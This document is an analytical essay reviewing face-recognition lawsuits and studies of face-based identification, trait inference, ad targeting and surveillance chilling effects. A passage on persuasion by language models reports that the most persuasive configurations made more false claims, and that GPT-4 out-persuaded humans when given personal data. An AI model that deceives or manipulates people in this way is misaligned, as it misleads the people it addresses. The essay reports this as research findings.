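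Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, read "behavioural monitoring" broadly for the higher tribunal, holding that it can include automatically collecting and sorting data so that somebody else can profile a person later, even if no human is watching. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's claim that its technology does not monitor behaviour. The claim has some merit, because matching two pictures only establishes who someone is. For the same reason, face searches fit poorly into Zuboff's theory of predicting behaviour.

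The broad reading seems right for this product because the customer gets links to pages about the person as well as a match. The distinction may soon matter less. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental Clearview tool that could research a person's background and associates after finding a match.

The campaign group Privacy International argued against Clearview in court on the issue of foreign customers. In the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*, its programme director warns that agencies could otherwise outsource intrusive work to companies outside the law. This is a strong argument, because although a foreign government may be immune from British regulation, it is hard to see why its supplier should be.

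### The American settlement

American plaintiffs sued after the *New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020. Their strongest claims were under the Illinois law. If a million Illinois residents had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion. But the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and the mediator, a retired judge, attested that it could not pay even tens of millions.

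The lawyers therefore agreed that everyone in the gallery would share the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million on that valuation. Split among 100 million people, this would average roughly 50 cents each before lawyers' fees. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. None of the eight original plaintiffs' representatives agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did.

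Two objectors appealed the Clearview settlement. Public Citizen, the advocacy group behind the appeal, argued that the deal in effect made the victims endorse the practice they had sued over. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors, partly because the settlement did not order Clearview to stop the practice, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

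The appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026, but on the narrower ground that nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. The court held that neither the stake nor the lack of an injunction was unfair in itself, so a similar deal could return. The ruling therefore gives people outside Illinois little reason to expect the courts to stop Clearview.

### The case for Clearview

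Clearview says it collects only what is already public. Canadian commissioners rejected this argument, and British Columbia's Supreme Court held that scraping a face requires consent even if the person posted it on a public profile, according to Torys' *Saving face(s)* (2025). In 2025, an Alberta court accepted the finding that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose, but held that the province's consent rules restricted too much use of material on the open internet. That concern is reasonable because a rule against collecting anything without consent would also cover ordinary search engines.

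In the United States, Clearview has a better legal case. Hamilton points out that the plaintiffs did not accuse it of hacking, and that the objectors had not named any statute its current business clearly violates. In states whose laws require opt-outs, the company has either offered them or stopped doing business.

As an ethical argument, though, "it was already public" does not account for the search Clearview made available, which finds a person's name from a photo of their face. A woman who puts her picture and name on a company website lets people who know her name see her face. She has not agreed to let anyone who photographs her at a clinic or a demonstration find out her name.

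Clearview also argues that the tool solves serious crimes. Its press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that an operation with a child protection group had located 34 missing children and teenagers. The release alone does not show how many of them the group would have found without face recognition. But a web gallery has a real advantage over a mugshot archive in such cases, because an abused child is unlikely to be in the archive and may well appear in a relative's photographs.

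Clearview's tool can help defendants too. A man charged with vehicular homicide in Florida said he had been the passenger. His public defender used Clearview to find the stranger who had pulled him from the car, and prosecutors dropped the case. The judge who first approved the American settlement accepted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear innocent people.

These benefits justify some searches, but not every search that a police force with a licence can run. In December 2025 police in Dallas were considering using Clearview to investigate trespassing and package theft. The company has described its work for the Department of Homeland Security as focused on child exploitation and cybercrime, but ICE's contract also covers attacks on officers. The pictures were first put to a new use when they moved from social media to the police, and that use is now widening. A rule requiring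 a serious offence and a warrant would preserve most of the benefit in the child abuse cases.

### Photo albums and dating profiles as training data

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In a 2021 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had extracted millions of faces from its users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop face recognition. Everalbum sold the technology to businesses under the name Paravision. The commission also alleged that the company had misled most users about whether face recognition was on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

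The business customers paid for software that users' pictures had improved, but nobody alleged that they received the pictures themselves. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the models as well as the wrongly kept photographs and templates, but it paid no fine. By then Paravision had announced a newer model that it said used no Ever data, so losing the old ones may not have hurt the company much.

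The dating site OkCupid gave its users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI start-up that wanted training data. In 2014 Clarifai's founder wrote to one of OkCupid's founders, who had invested in the start-up, that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint of March 2026, OkCupid handed over nearly 3 million photographs, with location and other information, and put no restrictions on their use. The FTC alleged that this breached OkCupid's own privacy policy and that the company then spent years concealing it.

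OkCupid and its owner, Match, settled without admitting wrongdoing, as PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reports. They promised not to misrepresent their privacy practices. The FTC had no power to fine them for these violations, and it did not accuse Clarifai of anything. Clarifai certified on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

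Clarifai has had contracts with the US military, but no public document connects those contracts to the models it trained on dating photographs. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many of these models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

### Facebook's templates

Facebook began computing face templates from its users' photos around 2010 so that it could suggest names for people in new photos. This new use of the photos stayed within the service, and no outside customer paid for it directly. Users in Illinois sued because Facebook had not asked for their written consent. The company settled for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law, sued in 2022 and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Neither case produced a trial verdict against the company.

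In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed the system and announced that it would delete more than a billion templates. It kept the underlying algorithm, according to the *New York Times*. Neither lawsuit established that Facebook had given governments its templates or let them search its collection of labelled faces, one of the largest in the world. This counts against the idea that a commercial face collection will naturally end up with the police. However, the photographs stayed online, and Clearview could make its own templates from the public ones.

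### Watchlists in pharmacies

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, paid for live face recognition and used it in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. The system's gallery held tens of thousands of pictures of people whom staff suspected of theft or other trouble. Many were poor images from security cameras or employees' phones. This was more a case of bad security work than of repurposing, since the shops took most of the pictures for roughly the purpose they served.

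In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system had produced thousands of false alerts, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent shoppers. It also alleged that false alerts were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. One picture set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 shops in five days, more shops than one person could have visited in that time. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition and an order to delete the images and any models built from them.

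If the allegations are true, Rite Aid exercised social control without government involvement by deciding who was under suspicion, and its customers could neither see the list nor appeal. The ban on its use of facial recognition came more than three years after it had stopped using the technology, and the company closed its last shops in 2025.

### Face search for everyone

PimEyes sells face search to the public. Subscribers upload a picture and get links to websites where the same face appears. The company says the service is for finding pictures of yourself, but it cannot be sure whose face a subscriber is searching for. A German data protection authority opened proceedings in 2022 that could lead to a fine, but no court has yet issued a ruling on PimEyes comparable to those on Clearview. In 2024, two Harvard students connected PimEyes to a pair of Meta's camera glasses and identified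 strangers in public. Their demonstration shows that this is possible, but not how often it would identify the right person.

Meta may build something similar itself. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was planning to add face recognition, internally called Name Tag, to its glasses. One version would recognise the wearer's contacts on Meta's services, and another could include strangers with public Instagram accounts. An internal document from 2025 proposed launching it while campaign groups that would criticise it were busy with other concerns. Recognising a contact is far less worrying than identifying a stranger, but the second version would again use profile pictures as a gallery for matching faces, even though Meta announced in 2021 that it was deleting its face templates.

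### Whether the remedies undo the reuse

| Case | Legal status | Images and templates | Models | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, abroad | Regulators' findings, some still under appeal | Several deletion orders, but the gallery keeps growing | Still in use | €95.7 million and £7.5 million in fines, apparently unpaid |
| Clearview, US class action | Settlement overturned | No deletion required | Still in use | 23% stake, now void |
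| Everalbum | Allegations settled | Deletion ordered | Deletion ordered | None |
| OkCupid and Clarifai | Allegations settled; Clarifai not accused | Clarifai certified deletion | Clarifai reported deletion | None |
| Facebook | Claims settled | Meta announced deletion of templates; photographs stayed | Reportedly kept | $650 million and $1.4 billion |
| Rite Aid | Allegations settled | Deletion ordered | Deletion ordered | None |

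Deleting models is the most promising of these remedies because it targets what the company gained from the pictures. It works best when it comes early. Clarifai had the OkCupid photographs for almost 12 years, long enough to win customers and replace its technology several times. Deleting the models later cannot undo the sales or the experience gained in that time. Outsiders also have little way to check a certificate of deletion, because they would have to confirm that files are absent from the company's own computers.

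Deletion affects a gallery more directly, because a search cannot return a deleted picture. This is also why Clearview resists deletion so hard. According to Burt, the company argues that a deletion order could end its business. But deletion does not remove results that agencies have already copied into their own files, such as the pictures linked to Sant.

Fines and settlements matter less to large companies than the headlines suggest. Meta took in about $118 billion in 2021, so the Illinois settlement cost it roughly two days' revenue. It still closed its tagging system that year, probably in part because of the threat of further lawsuits. Clearview, by contrast, has too little money to compensate everyone, and European regulators cannot reach the money it does have.

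Restrictions on sales have worked better. Clearview left Canada and gave up private customers, but it kept copying faces from the open web. The law has therefore had more effect on who may search its database than on whose faces are in it. This partly supports Cohen and Kapczynski, who expect legal rules to shape the trade in data.

### Which cases reach a court

These cases don't show how common such reuse is. Press reports preceded the official action against Clearview, Everalbum, OkCupid and Rite Aid, so a company that no journalist noticed would probably be missing from the record. Illinois has less than 4% of the American population, but its law led to settlements with Facebook ($650 million), Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million). This probably reflects who can sue in Illinois more than how companies handle face data there.

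The known cases could overstate or understate how common misuse is. Journalists and lawyers look for shocking cases, so the typical photo service may behave much better than Everalbum. But OkCupid's transfer became public only after five years, and the settlement came nearly seven years after that, so other transfers may still be hidden. To estimate the rate, regulators would have to inspect the training records of a random sample of companies that store people's photographs.

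## Experiments: what a face reveals and whether targeting changes behaviour

Lawsuits and contracts show who collected face data and who paid for it, but not how much a face reveals. Zuboff's argument also requires that a face reveal useful information, and that someone using this information be able to change what people do. Researchers have tested each of these claims in experiments, but rarely both together.

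### Putting names to strangers

In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014) tried to identify strangers by using commercially available software and public Facebook photographs. They started with a dating site whose members used pseudonyms. They found 5,818 profiles in one North American city, of which 4,959 had a face the software could detect. They also used a search engine, without logging in to Facebook, to collect the main Facebook photos of people who seemed to live in the same city, which contained 110,984 faces.

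Comparing every dating face with every Facebook face took about 15 hours. At least five people then judged the best match for each dating profile. A majority accepted the match for 610 profiles (10.5%), and at least two-thirds accepted it for 369 (6.3%).

The daters were anonymous, so nobody could verify these matches, and some of the 610 may be lookalikes. But many daters probably had no Facebook profile in the collection, so no software could have matched them.

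In the second experiment, the researchers used a webcam to photograph 93 volunteers on a college campus, then searched for them among 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network. Three graders all agreed on a match for 29 volunteers (31%), and each search took about three seconds. One man had told the researchers that his privacy settings would stop them finding him, but they found him in a photo on a friend's profile. This supports Zuboff's point that one person's privacy depends on what other people post.

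The researchers then tried to learn more about the 29, of whom 18 answered a follow-up survey. About 75% of the interests the researchers listed for them were right. The team also used birth dates and home towns to guess the first five digits of their US Social Security numbers. It guessed correctly within two attempts for 3 of the 18 people, and within four attempts for 5. Two random guesses would succeed 0.0028% of the time. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, and the method works badly for numbers issued since 2011, when the US government began assigning them randomly.

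All this extra information came from the profiles. The method used the face only to find them, so it needed no theory about how character shows in a face.

Repeating the experiment today would probably identify far more than a third of the volunteers, because recognition software is much better and companies such as Clearview and PimEyes have already built the galleries of face photos. Harvard students came closest to repeating it when they connected PimEyes to camera glasses, but they did not measure a match rate on a known group of people.

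### Guessing sexual orientation

Trait inference tries to learn about a person from the face itself. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study of 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. The researchers used an existing face recognition network to turn each photograph into a template, then trained a simple model on the templates to tell the two groups apart.

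The model, given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, picked the gay man 81% of the time. In the same test with women, it was right 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human judges managed 61% for men and 54% for women. With five photographs of each person, the model reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the test on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, without limiting them to one race or country. Accuracy was 68% for men and 77% for women. The basic finding held up, although the original test was more accurate for men than for women.

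### Why accuracy on pairs misleads

In a paired test, exactly one of the two people is gay, so the model only has to choose between them. That information isn't available for a crowd, where most people are straight, so false alarms accumulate as they do with street cameras.

In their notes on *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. They use the stronger model, which sees five photographs of each man, to rank all 1,000 by how likely they are to be gay. Given one gay man and one straight man, this model correctly picks out the gay man 91% of the time.

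| Men flagged, starting with the highest score | Gay men among them | Share of flags that are right | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 61 |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 47 |
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 23 |

When the model that was right about 91% of pairs flags 100 men, it is wrong about more than half of them. With one photograph per man, accuracy on pairs is 81%, and only about 30 of the top 100 men would be gay if the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

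Kosinski and Wang correctly reply that 47 in 100 is still nearly seven times better than picking men at random, and that overall accuracy is a poor measure because calling everybody straight would be 93% accurate but find no gay men. The model is unreliable for judging whether a particular man is gay, but it could help someone draw up a list of suspects. At the time of Leuner's study, at least eight countries could punish homosexual acts with death. Police there might act on such a list even if about half the men on it were not gay.

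### Bone structure or a choice of photograph

Wang and Kosinski argued that the model relied partly on fixed features such as the shape of the jaw, which they linked to hormones before birth. Their critics suspected that it relied on style. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. They could pick the lesbian from a pair of women 63% of the time knowing only whether each woman wore eyeshadow. Seven yes-or-no questions, about topics such as make-up, hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the face model's 71%.

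They also proposed that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger, while straight women tend to use a higher angle. The difference in angle could look like a difference in bone structure.

Leuner found no link between head angle and sexual orientation in his photographs, and his models still worked when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. He then blurred the pictures until little remained except patches of colour, but a model still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked the photographs until only a thin border of background was left. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture.

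A strip of background contains no facial features, so at least some of the signal comes from how people take and choose their pictures. These tests don't rule out a smaller contribution from the face itself.

If a model has learned to identify gay men by how they present themselves on a dating site, it should do worse when reused on passport photographs or street video, where they have not chosen the lighting or the pose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a study in which people identified gay men 58% of the time from photographs the men had posted themselves, but only 52% of the time from ones their friends had posted. States hold mostly official portraits, where signals from self-presentation should be weakest.

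### Political leaning

Kosinski's *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used one photograph each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of the photographs came from a dating site and the rest from Facebook. In the largest sample, his model picked the conservative from a liberal–conservative pair 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for human judges. Some of the model's accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative in the United States. When he compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

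Liberals and conservatives are roughly equal in number on the dating site, so base rates are less of a problem here. Even so, a model that is correct for 72% of pairs classifies only about 66% of single faces correctly (again assuming bell curves). Kosinski also left out the 17% of users who were centrists, the 26% who did not know their politics, and a few smaller groups. Using the model to label every user of the site liberal or conservative would give the correct answer for roughly a third of them, since half have no correct label.

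To remove the effects of style, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, photographed students and others at a private university under strict conditions. The 591 people in the analysis had put on black T-shirts, wiped off make-up, shaved, pulled back their hair and relaxed their faces. After controlling for age, gender and ethnicity, the researchers found a correlation of 0.22 between the model's predictions and people's answers to a political questionnaire. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

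The team compares the model's accuracy to how well job interviews predict success at work. The comparison is fair but less impressive than it may seem, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's politics. The model's typical error was only about 2% smaller than if it had guessed the average for everyone. On official photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13.

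Human raters reached 0.21 only when the researchers averaged 11 ratings per face, which they could do for just 145 faces. A single rater did no better than chance.

Conservatives in the study had slightly larger lower faces, but a slight head tilt might be enough to produce a correlation this small. Kosinski and colleagues told people to keep their chins level and checked that both ears looked the same size. The ear check can detect a head turned to one side, but not one tipped slightly back, which would make the chin look larger.

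*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes the whole field as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. It objects that researchers treat a model's accuracy as proof of a biological cause. This is a good objection to the hormone theory, but it doesn't show that the predictions are inaccurate. A campaign can use a rough guess at people's politics without knowing why the guess works.

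### Personality scores and careers

Employers might find a face useful if it predicted how someone would work. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with MBAs from leading American business schools. An existing algorithm scored each face on five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Its developers had trained it on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire. In the developers' tests, the scores correlated with those answers at between 0.14 and 0.36.

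The researchers identified the mix of traits associated with higher pay in the first job after graduation. The fifth of men with the most favourable mix earned 8.4% more than the fifth with the least favourable. For women the gap was 11.8%. Controlling for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, such as smiling and glasses, reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% among men and 7.3% among women.

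These gaps are differences between group averages, and they are very little help in predicting how one applicant will do. Starting pay for the middle half of the men ranged from about $89,000 to $179,000, while a gap of 4.3% of their average pay is less than $7,000. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

Guenzel and colleagues also did not have people's actual salaries. The data company Revelio Labs estimated pay from each person's job title, employer, location and experience, so the scores predict what kind of job people got more than what they earned in it. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits.

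These results could also reflect recruiters' bias. If recruiters prefer people who look outgoing, a face score will predict careers even if it measures nothing about character. Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this bias. In that case, an employer who screened applicants with the software would be automating other employers' prejudices and rejecting people for something they could hardly change. Guenzel and colleagues explicitly do not recommend such screening.

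Faces are a poor source of knowledge about people for a company that already has records of what they do. Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), used the pages that people had "liked" on Facebook. Given one person from each group, they could tell the Democrat from the Republican 85% of the time and the gay man from the straight man 88% of the time. Both figures are higher than those from a single photograph. Inferring traits from a face adds most when a company knows nothing else about someone, such as a first-time visitor to a shop. Even then, identifying the visitor would usually reveal more, because the company could use the name to find the visitor's records.

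### Whether expressions show feelings

Zuboff includes the emotions on people's faces among the things companies take. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the science of facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They argue that software can read anger from a scowl only if people usually scowl when they are angry, seldom scowl otherwise, and do both across cultures and situations.

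One review of studies found that people scowled in only about 30% of the cases where they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke, so software can detect a scowl perfectly and still be wrong about the anger.

Later tests have mostly had similar results. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, combined earlier experiments and found that people who felt one of six basic emotions showed the full expected expression 13% of the time, and at least part of it 23% of the time. Even in photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, Tuan Le Mau and colleagues (2021) found moderately consistent expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

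The best evidence on the other side is *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues. They used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or fireworks. About 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. Expressions are not random, so a shop that averaged thousands of faces might learn whether a display amused people. But Cowen's team did not ask anyone in the videos how they felt, and a pattern across millions of clips is weak evidence about one person's mood.

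This undermines Zuboff's complaint that Amazon takes knowledge of people's fear. Amazon warns customers in its documentation that Rekognition classifies how a face looks, not what the person feels. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its general face service, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are.

An inaccurate label can still do harm. Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services and found that both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. A guard who trusted such a system would treat innocent people as threats. For this reason, the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools makes sense even if the software cannot detect feelings.

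### Advertisements matched to personality

Kosinski (2021) writes that even a crude estimate of people's traits can "drastically boost the efficiency of mass persuasion", but he did not test this with faces. The best-known evidence comes from an earlier study he wrote with Sandra Matz and two others, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017).

In the first of three experiments, researchers advertised a beauty retailer to British women on Facebook. They guessed from the pages the women had liked whether they were extraverted or introverted. Some ads showed lively social scenes and others showed quieter ones. Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one. In the other two experiments, which advertised phone apps, matching raised clicks and installations by roughly 20%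 to 40%.

The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women. If half the women saw a matching ad, a 50% rise is roughly 5 extra purchases per 100,000 women. A retailer could reasonably pay for that, but 99.98% of the women who saw a matching ad bought nothing.

Even the 50% figure is uncertain. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. The researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected which members of that audience saw it, favouring those predicted to respond. The women who saw the matching ads may therefore have already been more likely to buy, so the study may have confused finding buyers with persuading them, a mistake Doctorow warns about.

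Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's software was unlikely to have produced the same pattern in three campaigns, with each ad doing better among the people it was meant for. The consistency supports their argument, but the software learns separately for each combination of ad and audience, so it could produce such a pattern. Only random assignment would rule that out.

Inferring personality from faces would weaken the effect further. Suppose software sorts people into extraverts and introverts from their photographs and is right two times in three. A third of them then get the wrong advertisement, which cancels part of the benefit from the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the advertiser gains only a third as much over sending ads at random as it would if it knew everyone's personality.

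### Personalised persuasion by language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a different message for every person, which makes personalisation much cheaper. Several research teams have tested these messages with random assignment, so their results avoid the problem with Facebook's ad delivery.

Some experiments found that AI was more persuasive when it had personal information about its audience. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence, measured mostly by readers' own ratings, when they were tailored to a reader's psychological profile. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status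 and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without this information, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

Larger studies that compared personalised messages directly with generic ones found that personalisation had much less effect. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) showed political messages written by GPT-4 to 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive on average than generic ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another team had 19 language models converse with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Some models moved opinions by around 10 percentage points, but personalisation added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion far more, and the most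 persuasive versions also made more false claims.

In the largest experiment, an AI that had no profile of the person but gave plenty of information persuaded almost as well as one with a profile. This is a problem for Zuboff's argument, which attributes the power to steer people to what companies secretly know about them. The danger from persuasive AI may be serious without depending much on surveillance.

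These studies are limited because participants gave the models only fairly basic information, not years of private messages, and because agreeing with a statement in a paid survey is easier than changing one's vote. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make better use of a profile.

### How far the effects go

Facebook's experiments, which Zuboff cites as proof that a platform can steer people, had small effects. In a 2012 study, Robert Bond and colleagues analysed a message that Facebook showed to about 60 million Americans on election day in 2010. People who saw it with pictures of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. In the 2014 mood study, Facebook hid some of the cheerful posts from users' feeds, and those users then wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

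Such effects could decide a very close election, especially if a dominant platform sent the message only to one party's supporters. That would give the company real political power, but it would not control any particular voter, and nearly everyone who saw the message would act as they would have without it.

One objection is that a single message tells us little about years of exposure. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied longer exposure, using an eight-month, $8.9 million online advertising campaign against Donald Trump before the 2020 election. Their experiment included 2 million persuadable voters in five closely contested states. The campaign did not measurably change average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall could be due to chance. If eight months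 of advertising kept so few Trump supporters at home, Zuboff's claim that targeted "deterrence" tipped the 2016 election looks even more doubtful. Opposing campaigns also advertise online, so their effects may partly cancel out.

Zuboff could answer that surveillance capitalists care what people do, not what they believe. A study of Facebook and Instagram partly supports her. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some consenting users' personalised feeds with chronological ones. Over three months, these users' political attitudes did not measurably change, but they spent much less time on the platforms. Meta had adjusted its usual feed during the election, which may have hidden some effect on attitudes but less easily explains the drop in time spent. Personalisation seems good at holding people's attention, which is very valuable to a company that sells advertising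 but less so to a government that wants obedience.

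## Surveys and studies of self-censorship: how people respond to being identifiable

The experiments on targeting tested whether companies can steer people without their noticing. Face recognition could also control people who know about it, even if nobody is punished, by making them avoid demonstrations or keep quiet. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people become more guarded online when something reminds them of surveillance, but much less evidence about face recognition in the street.

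### Why being identifiable might deter people

The simplest explanation treats a protester as someone weighing risks:

expected cost = chance of being identified × chance of punishment once identified × severity of the punishment

Suppose a civil servant thinks anyone identified at a demonstration has a 10% chance of losing their job, a loss she values at $40,000. Without cameras, she puts her chance of being identified at 1 in 200, so the expected cost is $20. If she thinks face recognition raises that chance to 1 in 2, the expected cost rises to $2,000. But if she expects no punishment, the cost is zero however good the cameras are. Face recognition should therefore deter people most where the government already punishes dissent.

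People respond to what they believe about a camera, so a dummy could deter them as effectively as a real one. They may also worry about future governments, since anyone who keeps the footage can search it again with better software.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, contrasts two legal scholars' explanations of why chilling effects occur. Frederick Schauer attributed them to fear of legal punishment and uncertainty about the legal process. Daniel Solove added that people conform to avoid other harms, such as the authorities labeling them deviant. Unclear rules strengthen both motives, because people who don't know what is forbidden tend to avoid some things that are allowed.

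Even a weak deterrent could reduce protest turnout a good deal, because someone who expects others to stay at home has less reason to go and a smaller crowd to hide in. Researchers have linked face recognition to fewer protests in Chinese cities, but this does not prove that people were afraid, since police may have stopped the organisers beforehand.

### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures

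Penney studied what people read on Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the PRISM programme. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He then compared the level and trend of those views before and after the revelations, a method called interrupted time series analysis.

The article on Hamas drew huge numbers of readers during fighting in Gaza in 2012 and 2014, so Penney also ran the analysis without it. Views of the other articles dropped by just under 25% in June 2013. Monthly views had been rising before then and declined afterwards.

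Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month. To isolate the effect of surveillance, Penney compared 30 of the articles that a panel of internet users had rated most sensitive with articles less likely to worry readers.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles related to terrorism | 26% |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | 19% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
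| Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |

The size of the chilling effect depends on the comparison. It is 24 percentage points against articles on infrastructure, 11 against all of Wikipedia and 7 against articles on the security agencies. Penney discounts the drop in views of the agency articles because it was not statistically significant, but it could still have been real. After he corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the last, the drops were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the agency articles, which strengthens his case.

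The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have exaggerated the result. It probably sent more people to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the fall could have been interest returning to normal. This effect explains the decline over the following year less well.

This design has the advantage of recording what people did. In a survey Penney cites, 28% of American writers said they had cut back on or avoided some online activities because they feared surveillance, but people tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy when asked. The readers he studied did not know anyone was studying them. They also had little reason to expect prosecution for reading an encyclopedia, so he thinks Solove's explanation fits them better than Schauer's.

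The result is harder to apply to a protest. A reader loses little by skipping an article, but demonstrators want public attention, and many have already accepted some risk of being recognised.

### Reminders of surveillance

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of the Boston bombing, because chance decides who is reminded of surveillance. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports one with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Karpa asked them about domestic politics and foreign affairs in November 2023, less than two years after mass protests there ended with hundreds dead. Before the questions, one group read that the government might be able to see their online activity, and another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential.

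The reminder of surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was about 6 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 1 point among the rest. Karpa attributes this gap to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. The promise of confidentiality made no detectable difference.

The average effect looks small, but it measures only the caution that a short text adds in a country where many people already expect the government to monitor them. The 3.3 points exclude anyone who would have kept quiet without the reminder.

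Festic, Büchi and colleagues also found self-censorship in an online experiment on data surveillance with a representative sample. Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no sign that surveillance affected these groups differently.

### Being watched in a laboratory

Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, tested whether cameras affect visual perception that people do not consciously control. They showed 54 undergraduates a flickering coloured pattern in one eye and a faint photograph of a face in the other. The brain suppresses the face at first, so the researchers timed how long it took to become visible. One group had seen live video of the booth where they would sit alone under several cameras.

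The watched group saw the faces after about 3.0 seconds, and the control group after about 3.8. A further experiment used striped patterns instead of faces and found no difference between watched and unwatched people, which suggests that the cameras had not simply made people press the button faster. The watched group did not become more anxious, and none of them thought the cameras had affected their performance. People may therefore not report some effects of surveillance because they are unaware of them.

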